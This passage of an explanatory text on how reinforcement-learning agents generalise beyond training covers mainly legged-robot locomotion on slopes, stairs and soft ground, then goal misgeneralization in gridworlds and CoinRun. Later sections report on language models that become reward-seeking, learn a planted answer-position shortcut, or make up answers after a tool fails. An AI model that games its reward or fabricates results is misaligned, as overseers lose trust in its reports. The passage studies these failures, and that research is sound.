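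*Keeping Jerk in Check* (2026) reports that, of six specialists trained for a smaller four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, the one trained on flat ground did best on terrain that had no specialist of its own. Even so, on one such terrain, a controller that fell back on the flat-ground specialist succeeded in only 20 percent of trials, compared with 73 percent for a policy whose specialists had trained together.

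Overlap between terrains explains these results better than difficulty does. A U-shaped staircase contains straight flights and turns, so a robot that practises on it also practises much of what the simpler staircases require. Georgieva's rough-ground task included every command in the flat tasks, and a gait that tolerates bumps still works on flat ground. A course of metre-long gaps contains no small gaps, so a robot trained on it gets no practice at crossing them. Hard terrain may also require a different way of moving, as when Cassie's slope specialist began to jump.

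### What training has to cover besides difficulty

Training needs to cover the full range of commands on every type of ground where the robot will receive them. It should also include milder versions of each obstacle, and these need to stay in training after the harder versions are added. The physical properties of the ground matter as well as its shape.

In *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Morisawa and colleagues (2025) trained a blind baseline policy for HRP-5P, a life-sized humanoid, only on a flat, rigid floor. In simulated episodes of up to ten seconds, it lasted an average of 5.6 seconds on ground with 1-centimetre bumps and 1.35 seconds with 2-centimetre bumps. They did not test this policy on obstacles or soft ground with the physical robot.

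They then trained the baseline further in three ways. One version was trained on uneven but rigid ground. With it, the physical robot walked over 3.5-centimetre obstacles in several trials, but on a soft mat it failed within a few steps in all five trials. Five failures in five trials are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 48 percent, but the contrast with the rigid obstacles is clear enough.

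A second version trained only on uneven, very soft ground. It could handle both the obstacles and the mat, but on an ordinary hard floor it struggled and twisted its ankles in a way that Singh and colleagues considered dangerous. They ran only one trial on the hard floor. If that trial is representative, soft ground is different from hard ground, not just more difficult, and training only on very soft ground does not prepare a robot for the full range of ground stiffness.

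The best version was trained with ground softness that changed about every half second. It succeeded in six of nine indoor trials and walked about 25 metres along a gently inclined street and 30 metres across a lawn. One indoor failure came from a safety cut-off that triggered too easily. The other two occurred when the robot stood on a slope or stepped over obstacles higher than the 4 centimetres used in training.

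Surprisingly, the robot typically failed on the slope while standing still with both feet on the incline. Singh and colleagues suspect that its state changes too gradually for the policy to detect and correct. Their network has no memory of earlier readings, which would make a slow drift harder to detect. Training on bumps or with brief pushes does not necessarily prepare a robot for the steady pull of a slope. Singh and colleagues expect that varying the slope during training would solve the problem, but they did not test this.

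A robot can fail on a slope even when the angle is within its training range. In *TTT-Parkour*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid with a depth camera on 200 simulated obstacle courses. Some consisted of wedges with slopes of about 30 or 60 degrees and heights of 13 to 35 centimetres. The team then built a real course of 30-degree wedges about 31 centimetres high and copied it into the simulator. The angle and height were both within the training range, yet the policy crossed the simulated copy in 0.3 percent of attempts. About 100 further rounds of practice on that copy raised its success rate to 97 percent. Zhu and colleagues point out that although most of the individual dimensions of their test courses overlapped with training, the shapes and placement of the obstacles differed. Training can therefore cover the range of each setting and still leave out the combination the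 robot meets.

How often a condition appears in training also matters. Georgieva also trained one shared policy on all five tasks, with stairs making up 15 percent of the practice at first. After about 1,500 rounds of training, the policy's success rate on stairs was still zero, probably because the easier tasks dominated the updates. It rose to 41 percent when Georgieva increased the share of stairs to 25 percent and started with lower steps, then to 59 percent when the share reached 75 percent. Because the step height changed along with the share, the share may not explain all of the improvement. Meanwhile, the policy's success rate at walking in all directions on flat ground fell from 99 to 80 percent, and it recovered to 92 percent only after Georgieva returned to a more even mix of tasks.

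The finished policy was the only one with a reasonable score on every task, but it was well behind the specialists on stairs and gaps. On gaps it succeeded in 37 percent of episodes, fell in 21 percent, and stayed up without completing the task in the rest. Georgieva also gave this policy the terrain type as input, which a robot outdoors would have to infer.

A shared policy does not always lose this much. On easy ground the loss may be negligible. *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* (2025) found that specialist and shared policies differed by less than 5 percent in the commands they could follow on flat terrain, but by much more on an oily floor. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned one policy on all 13 of their test courses at once. It needed more training, but averaged 99.6 percent in simulation, compared with 99.8 percent for 13 separate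 policies.

### The energy price of robustness

Judged by success rates alone, practice on rough ground seems to cost nothing on a floor. Energy use gives a different answer. In 2021, Siekmann, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, compared blind policies for Cassie that had trained with and without stairs. They measured the cost of transport,

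E / (M g d)

where E is the energy the motors use, M g is the robot's weight and d is the distance travelled. In simulation, at 1 metre per second on flat ground, policies trained without stairs averaged 0.38 and policies trained with stairs averaged 0.46, which is 21 percent more energy for the same walk. The extra 0.08 equals the work needed to raise the robot 8 centimetres for every metre it walks, or to climb a slope of about 4.6 degrees. Each average covers five seeds, and the spread between seeds was only 0.02 to 0.03.

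The extra energy goes into a different gait. A policy trained on stairs lifts the swinging foot much higher and brings it down more steeply, so the foot is less likely to catch the front of a step. Policies trained without stairs were almost unable to climb a flight of five 17-centimetre steps, though they had some success going down.

A robot can avoid part of this extra energy use if it receives a signal when stairs are near. Siekmann and colleagues gave a third group of policies one extra input, which indicated that stairs were within a metre. On flat ground, these policies had a cost of transport of 0.39 with the signal off and 0.47 with it on.

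Siekmann's flat-trained policies had never learned to climb stairs, so they had no stair-climbing skill to lose. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Imitation Learning*, began with a policy for a simulated Go2 that could already cross bumps, boxes and 17-centimetre stairs. They trained copies of it further, each on a single level of terrain, from flat to the hardest, with a penalty on energy use. For each level, they used the heaviest penalty that kept the error in forward speed within 0.01 metres per second of the original policy's.

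Training on flat ground could use a penalty 20 times as heavy as training on the hardest terrain could. The resulting gait was so regular that springs fitted alongside the motors could supply 95 percent of the power. A spring's force depends only on the angle of the joint, so it can replace a motor only where the same movement repeats with the same force. The copy trained on the hardest terrain varied its movements more, and springs could supply only 28 percent of its power on the same flat ground.

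On hard terrain, the copies trained on easy ground followed their commanded speed substantially worse than the copies trained on hard terrain. Further training on flat ground had removed an ability that the original policy had, and tests on flat ground did not reveal the loss. Because the energy penalty and the terrain changed together, the experiment cannot show how much of the loss each one caused. The two tend to go together in practice, since a heavy energy penalty does little visible harm on flat ground.

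Training discards the safety margin because the margin costs reward in every flat episode and earns it back only in episodes with difficult ground. Suppose that a robust policy earns c points less than a fragile one on flat ground and G points more on a ramp, and that ramps make up a share p of the episodes. The robust policy has the higher average return only if

p > c / (c + G)

In the earlier example, where the robust policy gave up 2 points on the floor to gain 98 on the ramp, ramps must make up more than 2 percent of training for the robust policy to score higher overall. If it gave up 10 points instead, the threshold would be 10 percent. With no ramps at all, even the smallest loss on the floor tips training towards the fragile policy. The motor torque term in Siekmann's reward could account for at most about 3 percent of the total, but the policies trained without stairs still ended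 up with the gait that used less torque.

The robust policy is better when a terrain's share is above the threshold, but training can still fail to find it. A 15 percent share of stairs was not enough for Georgieva's shared policy.

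## Policies that climb slopes they never trained on

Most of the flat-trained robots described so far fell or slowed down on slopes, but a few policies have handled slopes or stairs that were not in their training. A simulator can produce many of the forces, tilts and contacts of a slope without including one, and a policy trained under these conditions may cope with a real slope.

### Many gaits from one flat floor

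Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, trained a policy for the four-legged Unitree Go1 only on flat ground, then took the robot over kerbs, up stairs and through thick bushes. They started from the problem of underspecification, where many ways of walking earn the same return on flat ground but ordinary training settles on one.

They therefore gave the policy eight extra inputs that describe a style of walking: three for the timing between the feet, and one each for stepping frequency, body height, body pitch, stance width and foot lift. The training program set these inputs at random and rewarded the robot for matching them while following its commanded velocity. Foot lift ranged from 3 to 25 centimetres, so the policy practised high steps that the training floor didn't require.

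A human operator then chose the style to suit the ground. Slow steps with a high foot lift got the robot up stairs, while quick steps let it sprint on a slippery surface. A wide stance kept it upright when someone shoved its legs, but the sprinting gait did not.

Margolis and Agrawal measured a modest gain in simulation. On ground with platforms up to 16 centimetres high, the robot survived an average of 88 percent of a ten-second episode with a trot and 82 percent with a bounding gait, compared with 83 percent for an ordinary flat-trained policy without the style inputs. All of them survived full episodes on flat ground. Margolis and Agrawal also demonstrated the robot outdoors but gave no success rates. The extra styles somewhat reduced its sprinting performance on flat ground.

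The training on flat ground also included the equivalent of gentle slopes. The simulator varied the robot's load, motor strength and friction, and it shifted gravity by up to 1 metre per second squared. A sideways shift of that size tilts gravity about 6 degrees from vertical, so a robot on a level floor experiences the same forces as it would on a slope of that angle. The tests concentrated on steps, bushes and shoves, so they don't show how steep a slope this policy could climb.

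### Forty degrees with no slopes in the data

*GRoQ-LoCO* (Narayanan PP, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) tested much steeper ground in simulation. A single blind policy learned to imitate two kinds of expert controller, one for flat ground and one for stairs and uneven terrain, from recordings of them running on several four-legged robots. The recordings included steps of up to 17 centimetres but no slopes.

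The team then commanded robots to walk at 1 metre per second on smooth and rough slopes of 25, 30 and 40 degrees. Five robots weighing 21 to 70 kilograms (Aliengo, B1, B2, Stoch5 and the 56-kilogram X30) succeeded on every slope. The 13-kilogram Lite3 succeeded at 25 and 30 degrees but failed at 40 on both surfaces.

These results are reported as single passes or failures, without success rates, so a pass at 40 degrees could mean that the robot nearly always climbs the slope or that it climbed it once. The simulated surface must also have had high friction, because a robot needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.84 to stand on a smooth 40-degree slope. The physical Stoch5 also walked on slopes, but Narayanan PP and colleagues don't give their angles.

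The policy's range probably comes largely from training on stairs. All five training mixtures the team compared included stair climbing, so the experiment does not show how a policy trained only on flat walking would perform. More varied recordings also helped. The small Go1 climbed 21-centimetre steps only with the most varied mixture, which contained both kinds of walking from three other robots. With the other four mixtures, it could climb 17-centimetre steps. None of the recordings came from a Go1.

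### The parts of a slope

A staircase with 17-centimetre steps and treads 30 centimetres deep rises at about 30 degrees. If a robot stands still on it with its feet where they would be on a 30-degree ramp, its joint angles and gravity reading are the same as on the ramp. If each foot also carries the same force, the joint torques are the same, because they depend on the positions of the feet and the forces on them, not on the angle of the surface. The main difference is that a level tread supports the foot from below, whereas on a ramp only friction stops the foot from sliding.

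Other training conditions supply other parts of a slope.

| Condition in training | What it shares with a slope | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning gravity over a level floor | All the forces | The step from level ground onto the slope |
| Stairs | Body tilt, leg positions, joint torques | The need for grip along the surface |
| Off-centre load | More weight on the rear feet | The downhill pull |
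| Slippery floor | Little grip to spare | The downhill pull and the tilt |
| Brief pushes | A force along the ground | The duration of that force |

When a robot faces uphill with its body parallel to the ground, more of its weight rests on its rear feet. If its centre of mass is at height h, a slope of angle α has the same effect on this weight distribution as a load that moves the centre of mass back by h tan α on flat ground. For a height of 30 centimetres and a 10-degree slope, that distance is about 5 centimetres.

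A slippery floor can be compared with a slope in a similar way. After friction has held the robot in place, the grip left for speeding up uphill, as a fraction of its weight, is

μ cos α − sin α

On a 20-degree slope with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the grip left after countering gravity's downhill pull is 0.41 times the robot's weight, about the same as on a level floor with a coefficient of 0.41. *Walk These Ways* used friction coefficients as low as 0.40, so its policy had already trained with that little grip.

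Brief pushes are a weaker substitute, and making them stronger did little for Wang and colleagues' robot on slopes.

Gentle slopes in training can also prepare a robot for steeper ones. In the worked example, the best gain for flat ground with varied starts was 23 when the effort penalty λ was 0.001, and the robot could climb about 10 degrees. Now suppose that the training slopes tilt up and down equally often. In a long episode, the steady speed error dominates the cost, which for each second on a slope is

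(m g sin α)² (1 + λk²) / (b + k)²

and this is lowest at

k = 1 / (λb)

The best gain is now 100, which lets the robot climb slopes of up to about 37 degrees. This gain does not depend on the angle α, so in this model training on 5-degree slopes produces the same gain as training on 20-degree slopes. A legged robot has less room for error, because its motors have limits and its feet can slip or trip. But a response that grows in proportion to the disturbance can still carry a robot some way past the steepest slope it trained on.

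### How domain randomization works and where it stops

Under domain randomization, a gait that depends on one exact value of friction, load or motor strength loses reward in many episodes, so training discourages it. The policy can then handle a slope without detecting it, if the slope's forces resemble the variations in training. If those variations leave out an important force, the policy may still fail, like the friction-randomized Go2 that fell in some trials across the sandy incline.

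Widening every range makes some episodes physically impossible. If a designer draws friction coefficients evenly from 0.4 to 1.0 and slopes evenly from 0 to 30 degrees, about 4 percent of the episodes have a slope too slippery to stand on. Margolis and Agrawal point out that very wide variation makes learning hard for this reason, so designers usually vary selected properties within restricted ranges.

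A second limit is that a policy with no information about the hidden conditions must respond to all of them in the same way. In the worked example, the constant push that suits a climb is too strong for a descent, and training on both leaves the push at the value for level ground. A walking policy without this information tends to adopt a cautious gait that is tolerable in all the conditions but not ideal for any of them. The extra energy that stair-trained policies used on flat ground is one drawback of such a compromise.

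### Terrain curricula

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing better attempts with worse ones. Early in training, a robot on a 20-degree slope may fall within half a second on every attempt, and the differences between those attempts contain little information about how to climb. A terrain curriculum starts the robot on ground where some attempts succeed, then changes the training distribution p(c) as the robot improves, so that much of its practice is near the limit of its ability.

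Practicing on easy slopes before hard ones does not by itself extend the range of slopes in training, because a person still chooses the steepest one. A robot that stops practicing on easy ground may also lose the ability to walk on it, just as the simulated biped lost the ability to cross small gaps.

A curriculum can also apply to something other than terrain. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, kept the difficulty of their bumpy simulated ground fixed and gradually increased the penalties for effort and rough movement, along with the variations in mass, friction and motor strength. The penalties began very small because a robot trained with the full penalties from the start learned to stay still.

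### Estimating hidden conditions from recent motion

A robot that can work out its conditions does not have to settle for one compromise. The robot in the worked example could calculate the downhill pull from its own push and speed:

m g sin α = u − b v − m dv/dt

With a gain of zero on a 5-degree slope, the robot loses about 0.08 metres per second in the first tenth of a second. The same push would have kept its speed constant on flat ground, so the loss shows that the slope is pulling it back with a force of 12.8 newtons. The robot could add that much force to its push and return to full speed.

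Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) applies this idea to the Unitree A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot. Kumar and colleagues trained the system in two stages. In the first stage, the simulator supplied the true values of 17 hidden quantities, including the load, the friction, the strength of each motor and the local height of the terrain. One network compressed these into eight numbers, which the policy used as extra inputs while learning to walk.

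A physical robot cannot look up those values, so in the second stage another network learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of sensor readings and actions. This is possible because the same command moves a leg differently when the ground is slippery or the load is heavy. The second network trained while the robot walked using that network's estimates, which were poor at first, so its training data included stumbles as well as good walking. Data aggregation helps imitation learning in the same way.

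Kumar and colleagues tested the method in simulation on slightly wider ranges than in training. The payload, for example, went up to 7 kilograms instead of 6.

| What the policy knew about its conditions | Success rate | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| The true values, compressed to eight numbers | 76.2% | 1.35 m |
| RMA's estimates of the eight numbers | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Nothing (domain randomization only) | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
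| Estimates of the physical quantities themselves | 56.5% | 1.17 m |

With half a second of motion, the policy therefore did almost as well as with the true values. The policy with randomization alone did worse, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. Estimating every physical quantity separately did worse still. Several quantities can have the same effect on the robot's motion, so it may be impossible to tell them apart, and the robot only needs to know how to respond in order to walk.

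The physical robot climbed a 6-degree incline indoors. Outdoors, it walked down a mud pile in every trial and crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80 percent of trials, although the ground beneath them sloped steeply sideways. It got down the steps of a hiking trail in 70 percent of trials, although it had never trained on stairs. Sudden drops on the steps, or several rocks blocking its legs at once, sometimes made it fall.

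Although the training was varied, the simulator ended an episode when the robot's body pitched by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. The policy therefore never practiced walking straight up a steeper slope with its body parallel to the ground, and the 6-degree incline was too shallow to test this.

Estimates from motion can also transfer better than explicit descriptions. Narayanan PP and colleagues gave their policy each robot's physical measurements, such as its weight and leg lengths. This added an input that could differ from training, and the measurements of the Go1 and the Lite3 were unlike those in the training recordings. Both robots collapsed as soon as they tried to walk. A policy trained on the same recordings without these measurements got both robots up 17-centimetre steps.

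### From flat recordings to steep streets

Policies with a memory of recent motion have since controlled robots on long outdoor walks. In *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024), Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to control Digit, a 1.6-metre humanoid. The blind policy first learned to predict the next action in recordings of walking on flat ground, which came from an earlier policy, a conventional controller and human movement. It then trained further, by reinforcement learning, on hills, steep slopes, rough ground and obstacles.

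Digit completed five hikes totalling about 4.3 miles, or 7 kilometres. It also walked up and down San Francisco streets with a grade of 31 percent, or about 17 degrees. It adapted its hip and knee movements to the slope using only its recent sensor readings and actions. Because the second stage of training included steep slopes, these walks are evidence that flat-ground training works as a starting point, not that it can replace training on slopes. Neither stage included the sand, mud and water that Digit crossed. In 2026, another humanoid walked on slopes of up to 20 degrees in the physical tests in *UniPoint*, and the slope-trained Go2 crossed grassy hills.

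A comparison in simulation suggests that training on gentle slopes prepares a humanoid less completely than it prepares the robot in the worked example. An earlier Digit policy had trained for more than a billion steps on smooth ground, rough ground and gentle slopes. It did about as well as the newer policy downhill, but uphill its success rate fell rapidly as the slope steepened, while the newer policy's declined gradually. Their training methods also differed, so the newer policy's steeper training slopes may account for only part of the gap.

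### Just outside the chosen range

Engineers can test whether a policy depends on the exact limits of its training range by running it slightly outside that range. Castillo, Lodha and Hereid (2025) did this in *Learning Terrain Aware Bipedal Locomotion via Reduced Dimensional Perceptual Representations* with a simulated Digit robot that received a compressed map of the terrain. They had trained it on slopes, hills, stairs and square steps, and they counted a trial as a success if it walked for nine seconds without falling. When they extended the terrain settings beyond the training range, success rates stayed high on hills and square steps and fell slightly on slopes and stairs.

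They describe the extension as 20 percent, but the limit on the slope setting rose only from 0.20 to 0.22, or 10 percent. If the setting is in radians, the steepest slope went from about 11.5 to 12.6 degrees. Most of the test slopes may also have been within the training range. In training, the slope settings followed a bell curve centred on level ground with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the test used the same curve and changed only its limits, fewer than one slope in ten was outside the old range. In that case, the high overall success rate is weak evidence about steeper ground, and even a small drop could reflect frequent falls on the few new slopes.

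Castillo and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to how Digit lands. Its lower-level controller keeps the swinging foot level, whatever the angle of the ground, and the learned policy chooses where the foot lands but not how it tilts. More practice on slopes could improve the policy's foot placement, but the feet still would not tilt to match the ground.

Some conditions are hard to include in any training range. Thick bushes are difficult to simulate because they bend against the robot's whole body, and they look like a solid wall to a depth sensor. Margolis and Agrawal's flat-ground policy could produce a gait that got their robot through bushes, but it could not select that gait itself. A person had to adjust the robot's stepping frequency and foot lift on the spot.

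### What varied training can favour

Varied training favours whatever earns reward across the variations, which may not be what the designers intended. Language models also learn by reinforcement, and some may become reward-seeking, doing whatever they expect a grader to score highly instead of the task itself. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during such training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it is rare at the start. An earlier experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking,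 but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3. Both experiments compared stages of training rather than more and less varied training, so neither tests the prediction about variety.

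## Agents that stay capable after the shift: the lava bridge and the moved coin

A robot that falls on a slope has visibly lost the ability to walk there. An agent can also keep its skills after a shift but use them to do something its designers did not want, and counting falls would not reveal this. Two experiments in simple simulated worlds, from 2017 and 2022, help to distinguish these two kinds of failure.

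### The lava world

Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind built a set of small test worlds for *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Each is a board of at most 10 by 10 cells, and the agent moves one cell at a time. In the lava world, the agent starts in the top-left corner and the goal is in the top-right corner. One patch of lava lies along the top wall between them and another along the bottom wall, with a bridge of safe ground between the patches. The agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 50 for reaching the goal. Stepping into lava brings a penalty and ends the episode.

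In the test, the bridge shifts one cell up or down at random. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) explain in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* that the shortest route in training runs right beside the lava, so when the lava spreads into the next row, it blocks that route.

The team trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They plot the training returns without giving the exact numbers, and report that with some tuning both algorithms learned to collect the visible reward quite well. A direct route earns about 40 points. In the shifted world, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. For comparison, an agent that pushed against a wall for all 100 steps of an episode would score −100.

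The agents' observations included the contents of every cell, so they had the information they needed. Like the robot that fell on the sand, they sensed the change but had not learned how to respond to it.

Leike and colleagues describe two ways to solve the problem. The agent can sense the lava and steer around it, or it can take the route that stayed farthest from the lava in training, which works even when it cannot sense the change. Training on one fixed layout encourages neither. While the lava never moves, an agent that looks for it gets the same reward as one that repeats a memorized route. Keeping one more row away from the lava adds a step down and a step up, which lowers the score by 2 points. Training therefore removes that margin, just as a power penalty removes foot lift on a level floor.

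Whether the lava agents stayed capable is debatable. They could still move as well as before, because moving on a grid doesn't require balance. Some ran straight at the lava, as they might if they had memorized a route, but others bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. Leike and colleagues call this behaviour erratic, so it is closer to losing an ability than to competently pursuing a different goal.

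Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, later tested four language models from 2025 on a text version of the same world. The models received the grid and the list of possible moves, but no training on the task and no statement of the goal. Average scores ranged from −54.7 to −6.5, with 50 steps allowed per episode. GPT-5-mini recognized the lava but sometimes misjudged its own position, and moved up into a lava cell after concluding that it was level with the gap. This is also a failure of ability. Because these models had not practised on an earlier layout, their scores measure how well they handle an unfamiliar task, not how much a shift hurts them.

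### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a clearer case in CoinRun, the platform game that Cobbe's team had used to measure overfitting. The agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. The agent trained on 100,000 levels with widely varied obstacles, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, against a wall.

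For the test, the team put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles.

They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent still acts capably under new conditions but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different reward from the one it trained on. The training reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. But running to the end earned the same return as going to the coin, and the agent learned to run to the end.

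Varied training is part of what makes this failure possible, because an agent needs varied practice to develop skills that survive a shift. Langosco and colleagues point out that agents trained with too little variety tend to memorize simple sequences of actions, which break down when conditions change. Domain randomization can therefore keep an agent upright without ensuring that it goes to the right place.

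The team remedied this by varying the coin's position as well. When they placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels, the agent missed it much less often, and larger shares helped further. Unlike a robot's safety margin on flat ground, going to the coin doesn't reduce reward on ordinary levels, so in principle any share above zero is enough.

In practice, training stops a little short of the best possible policy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyse what this allows. Scale all returns to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that training may stop at any policy whose average is within ε of the best. If the levels that expose a wrong goal make up a share α of training, failing on all of them lowers the average by at most α. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can therefore be an acceptable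 result of training whenever

α ≤ ε

The share of training levels that had to be changed in these experiments depended on the task. A simulated mouse learned to go to the cheese instead of a dish when the two were apart in about 1 percent of training levels. When the cheese usually lay in one corner of the maze, it had to be elsewhere in about 10 percent of levels. The 2 percent in CoinRun may therefore not be enough for other tasks.

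They also tried training that repeats the levels on which the agent's return falls furthest short of the best achievable. In the corner maze, this prevented the failure even when only 1 percent of the training levels were revealing. But the method depends on a good estimate of the best achievable return. In a harder task with keys and chests, one version that estimated that return from the agent's own past results did worse than ordinary randomization.

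### Separating a wrong goal from a lost ability

Langosco and colleagues counted the two failures separately in CoinRun. They recorded a loss of ability when the agent died or got stuck on levels like those in training, and goal misgeneralization when it missed a randomly placed coin and reached the end of the level.

They also give a formal test. For a path τ that the agent takes, they compare two probabilities: p_agt(τ), the chance that a policy seeking some goal would produce it, and p_dev(τ), the chance that a simple device reacting only to what is in front of it would do so. Each is an average over many possible goals or devices. The policy has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and, on average over its paths,

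p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

On a small grid, this test gave a 99.99 percent probability that a goal-seeking agent had produced the paths leading to the goal's old location. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route, the probability was 7 percent. But the team scripted these paths to represent the different failures, so the test has not been tried on the messier behaviour of trained policies. They also say the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

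By this standard, a failure can be mislabeled as goal misgeneralization. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case study of goal misgeneralization in *Dist Shift*, the Farama Foundation's version of the lava world, which has one layout for training and another for testing. The policy was simple enough for a person to read as a set of rules, which usefully showed in advance that it would not generalize. But when the goal or lava moved, the agent got stuck, which is a loss of ability.

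Even when an agent is clearly capable, it can be hard to tell which goal it has learned. The CoinRun agent might have been running to the wall at the end or just running right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. However, the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward, predicted the most reward just before the wall.

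Those predictions hardly changed when the coin was absent. Unlike the predictions in the relay experiment with simulated walkers, they would have given no warning of the failure.

### What the walking robot has in common with the coin agent

In all three cases, something stayed fixed in training that later changed, and two behaviours earned the same return until it did.

| Agent | Fixed in training | Behaviours with equal returns | What happened after the change |
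|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | Level ground | Weak or strong reaction to a steady pull | It fell |
| Lava agent | Position of the lava | Repeating a route or looking for lava | It ran into lava or pushed against a wall |
| Coin agent | Coin at the end | Running right or going to the coin | It ran past the coin to the end |

Walking robots can also fail while remaining capable. If the Go2 that stopped partway across the sandy incline had learned to stand still because that was safer in training, its failure was more like the coin agent's than like a fall.

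According to Langosco and colleagues, a wrong goal may be more dangerous than a lost ability, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one can only cause accidents. This claim concerns the worst case, and in a typical case a lost ability can do more harm. An agent that misses a coin hurts no one, but a 30-kilogram robot can injure someone it falls on. However, when a robot falls, it stops and its operator knows that something went wrong, while an agent with a wrong goal keeps acting and may appear to be working normally.

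### Measuring robustness in agents that act coherently

In *Measuring and forecasting risks* (2021), written with input from Beth Barnes, Jacob Steinhardt asked researchers to propose ways of measuring such failures, citing an early version of the coin experiment. He noted that most robustness tests score individual classifications, whereas the largest risks come from failures of "complex, coherent policies". He therefore particularly valued robustness measures for tasks such as reinforcement learning, robotics and text generation.

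Larger models had generally done better on the existing tests, but Steinhardt cautioned against relying on this trend because it may depend on training data that already covers the changes in the test, and because there was early evidence that larger models do worse under some shifts. The request called for shifts outside the training data, measurements with proper controls, and evidence of whether a failure grows or shrinks as models get larger.

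*MESA* (2026) compares robot policies on matched tasks with and without a controlled shift. The success rate of the best policy, π0.5, fell from 87.6 percent to 84.5 percent when objects were in unfamiliar positions, and to 76.9 percent when the objects themselves were unfamiliar. These figures measure how often the robot failed, but not whether it fumbled the task or competently did a different one.

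Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured agents' goals directly. They trained agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in a maze, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. They summarized an agent's preferences by giving each object a single score. For 108 agents, these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the pairs that had not been used to calculate them, although nothing in training required the agents to prefer objects consistently. Goals from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal. An engineer who knows only the latest training task may therefore miss part of what an agent will pursue.

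It is harder to predict from general rules which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young's agents usually followed shape over colour. But in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) adapted the coin experiment to language models. They used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A, then shuffled the options for the test. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A 99 percent of the time and got 26 percent right, about what it would get by guessing. When trained with shuffled options instead, it got about 67 percent right.

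A language model's written reasoning helps show whether it has lost an ability or learned the wrong rule. Mishra and colleagues counted the cases in which the reasoning supported the correct answer but the model chose another option. For the 3-billion-parameter version, an AI judge put the rate at 66 percent, compared with 6 percent after ordinary training. A stricter check that used only the final number in the reasoning gave 19 percent and zero. The estimates differ in size, but both show that the model could often still do the mathematics.

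Larger Qwen models mostly did not learn the shortcut, though size alone did not determine which models did. Further training with shuffled options brought the 3-billion-parameter model's rate down to about 1 percent. But after the same training, two of the three 1.5-billion-parameter models still chose A on about 84 percent of questions from other subjects. A test on the original task can therefore miss a wrong rule that persists elsewhere. Mishra and colleagues also knew to count choices of A because they had planted the shortcut, but the developers of a real system would not know to do this.

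Language models that use software tools can also notice a problem but fail to respond to it properly. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on solvable tasks, then changed the requests, the tools, the tools' outputs or the whole subject area. In one test, a necessary tool failed and had no substitute. Agents trained by reinforcement learning often acknowledged the failure but made up an answer. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards designed as if every problem had a solution, which gave the agents no reason to refuse during training.

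Adding such cases to training can produce the missing response. Lv and colleagues tested this on agents that learned from example solutions instead of rewards. Adding examples of unrecoverable errors followed by a refusal raised the refusal rate in this test from 0.2 to 99.2 percent. The same examples did little to help the agents follow an instruction to switch tools.

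## Measuring the distance between training and deployment

Most of the failures described so far became apparent when a robot fell or an agent went to the wrong place. It would be safer and cheaper to predict them from a number that engineers can calculate beforehand. The most direct candidate is the distance between two probability distributions, one describing the conditions in training and the other the conditions in use.

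### Three distances

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions, P and Q, give to the same event. For a list of possible outcomes x, it equals

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable each outcome is under P than under Q:

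KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions, D(P‖Q), is infinite if P gives any probability to an outcome that Q rules out. Swapping P and Q usually changes the result, so it is not a distance in the strict sense.

The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a pile of sand and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting work as the amount of sand times how far it moves:

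W(P, Q) = min E[ d(X, Y) ]

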